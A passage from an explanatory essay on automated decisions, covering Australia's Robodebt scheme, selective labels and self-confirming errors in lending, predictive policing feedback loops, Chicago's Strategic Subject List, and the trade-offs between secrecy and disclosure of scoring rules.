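When the figures differed, Centrelink wrote to ask the person to confirm or update her income. If she did not reply or could not explain the difference, the system treated the averaged figure as her real income and raised a debt.

Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the public inquiry's account of how Robodebt reversed the earlier practice. Compliance officers used to examine the file, talk to the recipient and, where necessary, use legal powers to get information from employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier that nobody had told them to keep. The new process was meant to run almost entirely online. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 cases for each year, but Robodebt's original plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from three past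 years.

Deanna Amato worked full-time for the first half of the tax year and then became a student. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) recounts that Centrelink sent eight letters to an address she had left. She no longer received benefits, so she had no duty to tell Centrelink that she had moved. Centrelink raised a debt of $2,754, including a 10 per cent penalty, and she learned of it only when the agency took her tax refund of $1,709.87. After she went to court, Centrelink used the older kind of check, asking her former employer and bank for the actual figures, and found that it had overpaid her by $1.48.

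Officials defended averaging as the best available evidence, used only when people had not supplied anything better. But Amato's employer had better evidence, and she had not replied because she had moved. A discrepancy could still be a good reason to investigate, since some people with debts calculated by averaging turned out, on recalculation, to owe at least as much as the government had recovered from them. But it could not establish a debt by itself.

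#### How it lasted four years

The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It had many opportunities to discover the problem. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging. According to the inquiry, a pilot suggested that 60 per cent of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. By the end of May 2017, the tribunal that heard benefit appeals had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The government neither changed its practice nor appealed to a court that could have settled the question.

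The inquiry found that senior officials measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved. By those measures, a false debt counted as a success if somebody paid it. The errors therefore produced good results for the department, just as the biased rating in the illustration settled exactly on its target.

In November 2019, shortly before Amato's hearing, the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. In 2021 Murphy approved a $112 million settlement of a class action, on top of refunds of the money recovered. The court declared debts invalid if officials had relied solely on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person's income was constant. Murphy stressed the "profound asymmetry in resources, capacity and information" between recipients and the state. However, he saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a massive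 blunder more likely than a conspiracy.

The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with investigative powers, uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not had. In its July 2023 report, it concluded that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It found that officials had also deceived the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, when he examined the scheme in 2017.

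The new documents led to a second settlement. In June 2026, Justice Beach approved up to $548.5 million more in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, including $475 million in compensation. The claimants now alleged misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials had acted unlawfully and either knew it or recklessly ignored the possibility. Beach thought the case was especially strong for the period from 2017 onwards, but the settlement meant it would not go to trial. He also referred to many documented deaths connected with the debts. Some bereaved relatives can now claim compensation for psychiatric illness.

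A right to correct false data would have done little for the woman in the example, because both the tax office's total and her own reports were true. She needed to challenge the inference drawn from them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear path to review, and that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to audit such systems. An expert who compared the averaging rule with the fortnightly income test could have found the flaw without looking at individual files.

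### Can a prediction be inaccurate before the event?

People could use payslips to refute the debts Robodebt assigned them, because those debts were claims about the past. A lender that refuses a woman a loan because she seems likely to default is relying on a claim about the future, which no document can refute in the same way.

Some parts of a prediction can be wrong. If the model counted a payment as missed when the borrower had made it, the lender can correct the record and recalculate the score. The lender can also check whether the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 10 per cent of the people it gives a 10 per cent chance of default do default. But calibration is a property of groups, so it can leave open whether the prediction for one person is right.

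A lender might have 100 applicants, 50 with permanent jobs and 50 with temporary ones. If they all received loans, one permanent worker and nine temporary workers would default. Model A does not use job type and assigns everyone a 10 per cent risk of default. Model B assigns permanent workers a 2 per cent risk and temporary workers 18 per cent. Both models are perfectly calibrated. If the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 5 per cent, a permanent worker gets a loan under model B but not under model A.

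Everyone belongs to many groups with different default rates, and all of those rates can be correct. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A permanent worker can reasonably argue that model B is better because it uses more relevant information. But the lender can't keep adding details until the figure describes only her, because a group of one has no default rate until she has either repaid or defaulted. Model B also assigns almost twice as much risk as model A to the 41 temporary workers who would have repaid.

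If she repaid the loan, that would not show that 10 per cent was wrong, since model A implies that 90 of the 100 applicants will repay. Nobody knows beforehand whether she will repay or default, so even if the only accurate prediction for her is 0 or 100 per cent, nobody can yet say which. Her promise to repay doesn't settle it, because many people who default also meant to pay. If the lender refuses her, there will be no repayment record to examine.

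Nobody can know yet whether a loan applicant will repay, so correcting a prediction about her can only mean correcting the data behind it, taking account of something the model left out, such as a new permanent job, or labelling the prediction accurately. If a lender stores an 18 per cent risk of default as "high risk", the file omits the 82 per cent chance that she would repay, and a later reader may mistake the label for a record of something she did. She can ask the lender to mark it as an estimate and include its date and basis, without having to prove anything about the future.

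A temporary worker who would have repaid a loan may also have an objection that no correction would resolve. She could accept that 18 per cent is the right figure for her group and still think it unfair to be refused a loan because of what nine other people would do. The lender can't answer her by showing that its statistics are sound, because she hasn't disputed them.

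## Allocation of opportunities and errors that confirm themselves

A lender sees no repayments from people it refused, and a judge who keeps a defendant in jail cannot learn whether he would have offended if released. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, where a "label" is the outcome a model is supposed to predict. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it in 2017. The outcomes come only from people the decision rule accepted, so testing the rule against those outcomes gives a systematically biased result.

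When an organisation decides whom to accept, it also determines what evidence it will have later. This can produce a self-confirming error, a mistake whose consequences prevent or distort the evidence that would reveal it.

Some of these errors persist without growing, while others grow. Positive feedback amplifies a deviation, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, and negative feedback reduces one, as a thermostat does. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that some writers use "negative feedback" to mean feedback with bad results. Designers usually want negative feedback in the engineering sense.

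### An illustration: two groups of borrowers

The figures in this example are invented. A lender earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $400 on each default, so it breaks even when 80 per cent of borrowers repay. It approves everyone in a group whose estimated repayment rate is at least 80 per cent. At the end of each year, it moves its estimate for each group halfway towards the rate it observed that year. If it made no loans to a group, it leaves that group's estimate unchanged.

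Group A would repay 90 per cent of the time and Group B 75 per cent, but the lender's first estimates are 70 per cent for Group A and 85 per cent for Group B.

| Year | Estimate for A (truly 90%) | Decision on A | Estimate for B (truly 75%) | Decision on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | Refuse | 85% | Approve |
| 2 | 70% | Refuse | 80% | Approve |
| 3 | 70% | Refuse | 77.5% | Refuse |
| 10 | 70% | Refuse | 77.5% | Refuse |

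Negative feedback corrects most of the error about group B. As borrowers default, the error halves each year, and after two years the lender stops making loans that lose money. The remaining 2.5 points of error persist because the lender now refuses B and so gets no new evidence about that group either. This error does no harm, since the lender would also refuse B if it knew the true rate.

The lender's error about group A never changes. Of every 100 people it refuses, 90 would have repaid, and lending to all 100 would have earned it $5,000. The lender has no record of this missed profit. Nothing amplifies the error, so a lack of evidence is enough to keep reliable borrowers from getting loans, even without positive feedback.

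The lender therefore corrects errors in people's favour here, but errors against them persist only if they push its estimate below the cutoff and cause a refusal. If the lender had estimated A at 82 per cent, it would have approved the group, seen the repayments and raised its estimate.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

A decision can also produce misleading evidence. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that considers an applicant risky and charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

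Suppose, for example, that 5 per cent of a group would default at the bank's lowest interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk raises the rate enough to add half a point to the real risk. If the bank predicts p per cent, then 5 + 0.5p per cent default. The bank first predicts 5 per cent, and 7.5 per cent default. It retrains its model on the new data and predicts 7.5 per cent, and then 8.75 per cent default. With repeated retraining, the prediction settles at 10 per cent, because 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. An auditor who compared the bank's predictions with its defaults would then find that they matched, although half of the defaults result from the higher interest rates the bank charged.

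Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point. A model is stable if no other model would fit better the data that its own use produces, so retraining returns the same model. In symbols, let θ be the model's settings, D(θ) the mix of people and outcomes that results from using them, and ℓ(Z; θ) the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is about a case Z. A stable point θ_PS satisfies

θ_PS = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS)

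Here E means the average, and "arg min" means the settings that make it smallest. The bank compares models on data drawn from the fixed distribution D(θ_PS). To find the best model overall, it would have to draw Z from D(θ) instead, which accounts for how each candidate model would change people's behaviour.

The two can differ a great deal. If the bank in the example measures loss by the squared difference between prediction and outcome, its average loss at the stable point is 0.09. Predicting zero risk for everyone would cut the loss to 0.05, because only 5 per cent would then default, but retraining would never lead the bank to that prediction. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable point can even be the model with the greatest loss.

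Retraining does not always converge, either. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β how quickly the slope of the loss can change. In the example, ε is 0.5 and γ/β is 1, so the condition holds. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the same condition and notes that convergence is not guaranteed without it.

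### Retraining on the people who were accepted

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the bank sees what happens to everyone. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, drop that assumption and prove that retraining can then go as wrong as the range of possible models allows, even if predictions don't affect behaviour.

Their proof uses a population in which everybody would repay. Nine in ten have the value −1 on some feature and the rest have +1. The model multiplies the feature by a single setting θ, between 0 and some maximum, and accepts anyone whose score is at least zero. If the lender could see all the outcomes, it would choose θ = 0 and accept everyone. At any higher setting, it refuses everyone with the value −1 and sees outcomes only for the rest, who all repay. Retraining on those repayments pushes θ to its maximum, which makes the model's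 predictions as confident as possible while the lender still turns away 90 per cent of the people who would repay.

The example is contrived, since a slightly richer model could represent the fact that everyone repays. But Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated lending using FICO score data, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. An existing method that reuses data from earlier versions of the model did almost no better than one that used only the latest accepted applicants.

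Their own method gives each refused applicant a range of possible repayment rates, based on similar people whom the lender accepted, and trains the model against the worst case in that range. Of the methods they tested, it came closest to the model the lender would have reached with complete information. To set the range, though, the lender must know how much repayment rates can differ between similar applicants, and it cannot learn this from data on accepted people. In the main experiments, they assume this figure is known. In a further experiment, they estimate it from a small number of applicants accepted at random.

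### Five kinds of loop

Group A's problem and the high interest rate are examples of different kinds of feedback. Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers and sorted feedback loops by what the decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example from lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies | People who expect a refusal stop applying |
| Individual | The person | A loan alters a borrower's real ability to repay |
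| Feature | What the lender measures about her | Repaying a loan raises her credit score |
| Model | The data for retraining | Only approved borrowers supply repayment records |
| Outcome | The result the lender predicts | A high interest rate makes default more likely |

The model loop keeps the estimate for group A at 70 per cent, and the outcome loop raises defaults in the interest-rate example. Several loops can run together. If members of group A also stop applying, the lender loses the chance to correct its mistake, even if it later becomes willing to risk lending to them.

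Feedback loops can also remove an error. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that recommends content and at first underestimates one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error disappeared because the platform kept receiving accurate information about those users. In another simulation, users left if they received no recommendation, and one group shrank from about half of the platform's 1,000 users to 89.

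### Patrols that follow their own records

In lending, the evidence comes from people who received the favourable decision. Predictive policing, which uses past crime records to decide where to send officers, gets the most data from the areas under most suspicion, because police discover crime where they patrol.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model how police choose where to patrol using an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Every day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching area and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of that colour, which makes a return visit more likely.

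If both areas have the same crime rate, the police never learn this. The share of patrols sent to each area settles at a level that depends only on the starting balls and luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. If crime occurs on 10 per cent of visits to one area and 11 per cent of visits to the other, all the patrols eventually go to the second. The urn counts discovered crimes, which depend on the number of visits as well as the crime rate, so a small lead keeps growing.

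Ensign and colleagues then ran the urn model with police records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California. Dividing officers between the two areas with the most recorded incidents in proportion to estimated drug use would have put 56.7 per cent of them in the first area, but the model allocated all of them there.

Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they don't depend on patrols. If these reports and police discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives about 60 per cent for the first Oakland area, which is much closer to the right answer. This assumes that people in both areas report crime at its true rate. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol, a commercial system, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

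They also propose a simple correction. If 90 per cent of patrols go to one area, the police should discard 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there before updating the system, and only 10 per cent of those they discover in the other area. In simulations, the patrols then moved towards the correct split. The correction cancels the effect of patrol numbers, but it cannot account for offences that officers overlook or residents don't report.

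PredPol adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats one explanation, that the model suits earthquakes better than crime because seismographs are everywhere and record an earthquake wherever it happens.

In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore using real crime records. They compared PredPol with the older practice of hot-spot mapping in eight settings that varied the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents' reports counted. PredPol was the most accurate in seven settings and, measured by share of police, the fairest between Black and white neighbourhoods in five. Semsar and colleagues conclude that it also amplified bias faster, though by that same measure hot-spot mapping based on the latest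 month of data changed fastest in five settings. In some cases, the extra patrols went to white neighbourhoods. The feedback loop amplifies whatever differences between neighbourhoods the crime records already contain, so the direction of the bias has to be checked in each city.

### Chicago's list

Chicago's police scored people instead of places with the Strategic Subject List, which was supposed to identify those most likely to become victims or offenders in a shooting. The version that district commanders received in March 2013 named 426 people, chosen largely because police had once arrested them with someone who later became a homicide victim, or with an associate of such a person. The commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names.

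*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared people on the list with others who had similar risk scores, ages and arrest histories. Over the following year, being on the list made no detectable difference to whether someone was shot or killed, but listed people were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. They also had more contact with the police, but this did not explain the arrests. The police department's explanation was that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting.

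If so, the prediction partly confirmed itself, because the list helped bring about the arrests that seem to show it was accurate. Officers who start from a list may also miss a culprit who isn't on it. The evidence is thin, however, because the ratio rests on nine arrests among listed people and five in the comparison group, and the two groups may have differed in ways nobody measured. The arrests may also have been correct, in which case the list helped officers solve shootings.

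The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that the list held scores for 399,412 people by July 2018. Anyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor non-violent offence, received a score, while a person who had been shot but never arrested did not. The score counted arrests that ended in acquittal or without charges. People whom the police officially warned because of their score could face harsher charges at their next arrest. About 16 per cent of those with a score were confirmed gang members, but one district commander put the figure at about 95 per cent.

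Matias and Wright (2022), in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*, describe the system as a spiral in which each patrol produced new data about the people officers met, and the updated list led officers back to them. The evidence for this spiral is weaker than the evidence that police used the list to find suspects. The last two versions counted arrests and injuries but not ordinary police stops. The department also did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so during that period the spiral could not operate and scores could not fall for people who had stayed out of trouble.

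### Getting the missing evidence

The most direct remedy is to approve a random selection of the people the system would refuse. Suppose the lender in the illustration makes 100 such loans to group A. It estimates that 30 borrowers will default and that it will lose $5,000. In fact about 90 repay, it earns $5,000, and its estimate of the repayment rate rises to 80 per cent, enough to approve the whole group the following year. If the original estimate of 70 per cent had been right, the lender would have lost $5,000 confirming it, and 30 people would have had a default on their files. Valdrighi and colleagues leave the social harms of such experiments to future work. Such experiments are harder to justify when the decision is whether to release a defendant, because a stranger may be harmed. Random approvals also reveal only the group's repayment rate and do nothing for an applicant who isn't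 picked.

Outside data can sometimes replace the experiment. If another lender accepted the people this one refused, its records show how they repaid, though perhaps at a different interest rate. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this kind of disagreement to set bounds on the missing outcomes, comparing decision-makers who dealt with overlapping groups of people. The method works only when decision-makers disagree. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which analyses data from the hiring-assessment company pymetrics, found that people who applied for several jobs received the same result from different models considerably more often than its baseline predicted. If every employer rejects someone, there is no outside record of how well she would have worked. Outside data may also have gaps. Semsar and colleagues cite a simulation of Bogotá that used only victims' reports. It predicted fewer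 hot spots in districts where people reported less crime, whatever the true crime rate.

Audits are cheaper because they don't require anyone to make a risky loan, but they need access to the system and someone with the power to demand it. An auditor could see that the lender has made no loans to group A for ten years and has no recent evidence for its estimate, but she could not determine the true rate. If she checked the lender's fairness only among people it had accepted, she would miss group A. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) instead uses a second model to predict the missing outcomes, and examines how that model's errors distort the result. Audits can also come too late. Nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5 of Chicago's list, and when the evaluation of version 1 appeared, the department said it was already using version 5. The Inspector General's advisory came out in January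 2020, almost three months after the programme had ended.

Someone the lender refused can challenge the decision with facts that none of these methods would find, such as a debt that belongs to someone else with her name or a new permanent job. If she succeeds and gets the loan, her repayments also become the first evidence about people like her. The lender has to record them as evidence but interpret them with care, because people who challenge a refusal may be more reliable than those who don't. Most of the time and effort a challenge takes is hers, and many people never try.

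The challenge must also reach someone who can see the refusal. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) compares two arrangements in which a human makes the final hiring decision. In the first, software makes suggestions and the human sees every application. In the second, software screens the applications first, so the human never sees those it rejected and can correct its mistakes only for applicants it wrongly let through. Job seekers in the experiment preferred the first arrangement by about the same margin whether they were told the software made few errors or many.

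## Information asymmetry: what each side knows and the case for secrecy

Information asymmetry means that one side of a decision knows relevant things that the other does not. In automated decisions it usually runs both ways. When software mistakenly screens out a job applicant, for example, the employer has the software's conclusion but lacks the applicant's knowledge. She might be able to correct the mistake at once if somebody told her what the software had concluded.

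The decision-maker knows what data it holds, how the rule works, where the threshold lies and how thousands of other people fared. The decision subject typically sees only her own outcome. She can't tell whether a refusal came from a false record or from an unfavourable weight, so she may leave a false record uncorrected and spend months improving something that hardly counts. Slee (2019), in *The incompatible incentives of private sector AI*, gives an example from Rosenblat's research on Uber. Drivers saw "phantom requests" that vanished from the app before they could respond, which hurt their chances of a bonus that depended on accepting most requests. Uber blamed network problems and promised a fix, but drivers had no way to check whether this explanation was true.

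The decision subject knows her own circumstances and intentions, such as why she missed a payment and whether she is about to leave her job. When the decision-maker lacks this knowledge, it misjudges individuals, as Centrelink did when it assumed that people had earned their income evenly over the year. It also has to treat honest people with suspicion. A bank, for example, can't tell which applicants intend to repay, so it relies on proxies, which dishonest applicants can try to influence.

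### The gaming objection

Organisations often defend secrecy by arguing that people who know the rule will game it. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, give the example of a school that selects pupils by how many books their parents own, because children from homes with many books do better at school. If the school disclosed this rule, it would soon receive applications from families who had bought books without reading them. Hardt and colleagues define gaming as gaining an unintended advantage without breaking any rules. They connect it with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

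Their model, strategic classification, has two players. The decision-maker publishes a rule f, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal. A person whose real features are x then presents features x′, chosen to maximise

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where c is the cost of changing x into x′. Moving from refusal to acceptance gains her 2 units, so she makes the change only if it costs less than that. The decision-maker knows she will do this and looks for the rule that gives the right answer about the original x most often.

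### An illustration: cosmetic points

The figures here are invented. A lender wants to accept everyone whose true credit score is at least 620. Applicants can also buy cosmetic points, for example by opening credit cards they don't need, which raise the score without making them any likelier to repay. Each point costs €10 and the loan is worth €500 to the applicant, so anyone up to 50 points short will pay to reach the mark. (Someone exactly 50 points short breaks even, and the example assumes she goes ahead.)

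The lender notices the bad loans and raises the mark to 670.

| True score | If the published mark is 620 | If the published mark is 670 |
|---|---|---|
| 560 | No loan | No loan |
| 580 | Spends €400, gets the loan | Would need €900, no loan |
| 630 | Gets the loan | Spends €400, gets the loan |
| 680 | Gets the loan | Gets the loan |

With the new mark, the lender accepts exactly the people it wanted. But an honest applicant at 630, who used to pass without doing anything, must now spend €400 on credit cards she doesn't need. If there were one applicant at each score from 620 to 669, together they would spend €12,750, an average of €255 each, and none of this would appear in the lender's accounts. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls such costs to qualified people the "social burden" and shows that the best rule for the institution also makes this burden high.

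Secrecy could spare honest applicants the expense. If nobody could find out how to earn cosmetic points, the lender could leave the mark at 620 and the applicant at 630 would pay nothing. The gaming objection therefore has merit, because secrecy protects honest applicants as well as the lender if the method stays secret.

### When disclosure really invites gaming

The model is biased towards secrecy because it measures every decision against the person's original features. It therefore cannot account for someone who responds to a published rule by paying off her debts and becoming a better risk. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) excludes such improvement from its definition of gaming, along with strategic behaviour that corrects a system's mistake. Slee describes welfare caseworkers in Ontario who sometimes entered false data to stop the software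 from producing a result that contradicted their professional judgment.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that a disclosure seriously increases gaming only if four conditions all hold. The proxy must be loose enough to leave room for manipulation, people must be able to change the feature, the change must be worth making, and it must raise the score without improving the person's real eligibility. Cosmetic points meet all four. Age and past convictions fail the second condition, and repaying an overdue loan usually fails the fourth. An applicant also cannot game the lender's choice of training data, because she has no influence over it.

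A decision-maker can also make gaming more expensive. If a cosmetic point cost €50 instead of €10, only people within 10 points of the mark would buy any. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) estimate how hard different behaviours are to fake and use those estimates to design the decision rule. In a large field experiment in Kenya, their rules outperformed those produced by standard methods.

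This doesn't always work. Cofone and Strandburg accept that a secret rule that people could game is sometimes the best available, because a sound alternative would be too difficult or expensive to build. But they don't think decision-makers should decide when this is the case, since secrecy can also hide bias and careless design. They cite New York City's school admissions, where officials defended secrecy partly on the ground that parents would game the system. A pupil's chances depend on priority rules and a random number. Parents might list different schools if they knew more, but they couldn't manipulate the random number.

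### What secrecy costs

Secrecy creates its own problem if people respond to a rule they have had to guess. Suppose the lender raises its mark to 670 but doesn't publish it, and applicants conclude from their friends' experiences that the mark is 660. An applicant at 630 spends €300 to reach 660, and the lender refuses her. Another at 665 thinks she has already passed, spends nothing and is also refused. The guess is only 10 points too low, but the lender turns away everyone who started between 620 and 669, all of whom would have got loans if it had published the mark.

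Guessing too high does less damage. If applicants think the mark is 680, those scoring 620 to 629 give up, because reaching it would cost them more than the loan is worth. Everyone scoring 630 to 679 gets the loan but spends up to €100 more than necessary.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a firm that designs its rule to withstand gaming by people who know it, then keeps the rule secret. Everyone whose result changes because they guessed the rule wrongly is someone the firm would have accepted if the rule had been public. The paper calls the resulting increase in the firm's error rate the "price of opacity".

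One study used 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending site, to simulate how applicants would respond to a secret lending rule. When each applicant could learn from only a few other people's results, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 examples each, the increase was still about 4 points. With few examples, roughly half of the qualified applicants lost an approval that they would have received under an open rule. One simulated borrower would have been approved if she had left her application alone. But the lender had refused all but one of the people she could learn from, so she changed her details and was turned down.

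The price of opacity can also be negative, because people's wrong guesses about the rule sometimes cancel the firm's own errors. A firm that knew how people would guess could design its rule accordingly. But firms rarely know this, and Ghalme and colleagues point out that a firm that hides its rule from users also keeps itself from knowing what they will do.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, reach a similar conclusion about rules that change over time. In their model, applicants arrive one after another and know only earlier rules, as when a university publishes last year's cutoff. Each applicant acts on a weighted average of past rules, with a rule's weight shrinking by a factor γ for every step back in time. In the worst case, the decision-maker makes on the order of 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as it would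 if it revealed the current rule. For γ = 0.9, that is a factor of ten. An ordinary lender might make far fewer extra mistakes.

#### Telling people part of the rule

A decision-maker can also reveal part of the rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) gives the example of a firm announcing that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, without saying which. Candidates who are good at only one have to learn the other to be sure of passing, which favours those who are already good at both.

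In one of Hikri and Rosenfeld's simulations, a rule designed for full disclosure classified 88.4 per cent of people correctly. When the system could instead announce three possible rules and privately use one of them, accuracy rose to 99.2 per cent, and qualified people faced a smaller burden in getting accepted. The data were generated to show what ambiguity can do, and the model assumes that people always prepare for the worst case, so the size of the gain means little for real lenders. A more useful result is that uncertainty about the weights can sometimes raise the highest accuracy a system could reach, but hiding only the pass mark while the weights are public can't. In another simulation, the burden on qualified people first fell as the number of possible rules grew, then rose moderately. Hikri and Rosenfeld suggest that a regulator could limit how vague the system may be.

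Openness doesn't automatically help the people being judged, either. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026), a study of ride-hailing in which language models play the drivers, found that the effect of disclosure depends on how the platform dispatches trips. It also cites work by Wang and colleagues showing that revealing an algorithm often benefits the firm but not necessarily its users. Similarly, if the lender publishes its mark of 670, the applicant at 630 can get the loan and the lender gets a good borrower, but she has to spend €400 that she would have kept under a fully secret mark of 620.

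### Who learns the secret anyway

That saving depends on nobody learning the rule. Hardt and colleagues write that "secrecy is not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. In Germany, volunteers donated their data to a project that tried to reconstruct the credit bureau Schufa's secret scoring method. Cofone and Strandburg note that Uber drivers pooled what they knew in online forums and found loopholes, which the company then closed.

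An applicant with a broker, or with friends who have recently borrowed, can form a good estimate of a lender's secret rule, while someone new to the country may have nobody to ask. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes research in which people learn only from others like themselves, so differences in what groups can observe lead to unfair results. When some people can learn the rule this way, secrecy still lets the well-connected game the system, and others miss out on loans they deserved.

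Schufa has since become more open. In March 2026 it announced a score that uses 12 criteria instead of about 100, with a calculation that consumers are supposed to be able to follow. But *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) reports that journalists at the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung found that other scoring models still exist alongside it, including a separate one for mortgages. Someone who checks her published score before buying a house may therefore not see the score her lender uses. How much Schufa must explain is still in dispute. *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (ntv, 2026) reports that in October the Federal Court of Justice ordered the rehearing of four cases about whether Schufa's answers were adequate.

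### How closing one gap can open another

Whether or not the rule is secret, a lender that wants to stop gaming has to decide which responses to allow. If it bans cosmetic credit cards, someone must decide which cards are cosmetic. Slee argues that this draws the owners of algorithms into governing. People have a strong incentive to change how they present themselves when the change is easy, the algorithm is sensitive to it and the outcome matters to them. As people make these changes, the algorithm becomes less accurate, and its owner adds rules about acceptable behaviour, which Slee calls "guardrails".

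YouTube's recommendation system, for example, rewarded bizarre children's videos with millions of views, so people made more of them. After a critical essay spread online, the company removed channels under its community guidelines. Johnny Tanner had learned to make videos that the algorithm promoted, then lost his channel under a rule he had not understood. He said he couldn't find out what had prompted the removal and had no person to ask.

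People sometimes hurt themselves by trying to look better to a scoring system. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool predicts which children are at risk of abuse or neglect, and contact with social services can raise a family's score. Slee cites Virginia Eubanks's finding that some families therefore feel they have to withdraw from services that would help them. A ban on gaming the score would hardly help, since nobody could reasonably order a family to ask for support.

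Slee accepts that some rules need little policing. If a degree is easy for able candidates and hard for others, only the able ones will find it worth getting, so an employer can safely announce that it wants one. Cosmetic points on a credit score don't separate good borrowers from bad ones, because both can earn them equally easily.

The decision subject can also try to close the information gap by telling the system more about herself. König argues that people must disclose more about themselves to configure an algorithm. To adjust a scheduling assistant, for instance, a user has to decide whether she would rather it missed real meetings or invented false ones. König compares this to a self-administered psychological test and warns that companies that already profile their users would learn even more from the answers.

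König distinguishes such services from credit scoring, where people are the objects of the decision. The exchange may be even less equal in credit scoring. Suppose a borrower contests a decision by explaining that she missed two payments because she was in hospital. The lender now understands her record better and knows about her health, but she still doesn't know how heavily it counts missed payments. She would risk less by explaining herself if the lender could use what she said only to reconsider that decision.

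### What can be disclosed at little risk

Cofone and Strandburg argue that a decision-maker doesn't have to choose between revealing an algorithm and hiding it, because a system contains many kinds of information and the decision-maker can reveal each kind to a different audience. Their conditions for gaming apply to a lender roughly as follows.

| Information | Who could exploit it | Suitable audience |
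|---|---|---|
| Records about this borrower | Almost nobody, since the events are in the past | The borrower |
| Refusal and error rates for each group | Nobody | The public |
| Which factors count, and in which direction | People who can fake a factor cheaply | Usually borrowers |
| Exact weights and pass mark | People near the mark who can buy points | Borrowers, if the factors are hard to fake; otherwise an auditor |
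| Signals that reveal fraud | Fraudsters | An auditor or a court |

The records are the easiest case for disclosure. A borrower who learns that her file shows a missed payment in May can't go back and pay on time. She can only ignore the entry, explain it or prove it wrong. But disclosing an investigator's note that the bank suspects her of fraud might help a real fraudster avoid detection, so the note belongs with the fraud signals.

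Cofone and Strandburg would require decision-makers to publish error rates first, and to disclose more if the rates differed sharply between groups without good reason. They treat failure to produce the rates as a warning sign in itself. That seems too harsh on a lender that cannot know how many of the people it refused would have repaid, though the lender can always count its refusals in each group and explain how it estimated the repayments.

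Auditors are useful for checking weights and fraud signals, since they can examine these without revealing them to people who would exploit them. But auditors may have interests of their own, especially if the company they audit pays them. An audit also can't replace showing the borrower her file, since she is far more likely than an auditor to notice that a debt in it belongs to someone else with the same name.

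Companies also cite trade secrets as a reason for secrecy, and EU courts have had to weigh these against a person's right to an explanation. Cofone and Strandburg find this reason weak when a public agency commissions its own system, because the agency has already paid the developer under the contract.

### When people cannot leave

All of this matters less when people can go elsewhere. In the illustration, acceptance is worth €500 because the applicant has no other lender. Suppose a second lender would give her the same loan for €100 more. Acceptance by the first is then worth only €100, so nobody would buy more than 10 cosmetic points. The first lender could set its mark at 630, and the honest applicant at 630 would spend nothing.

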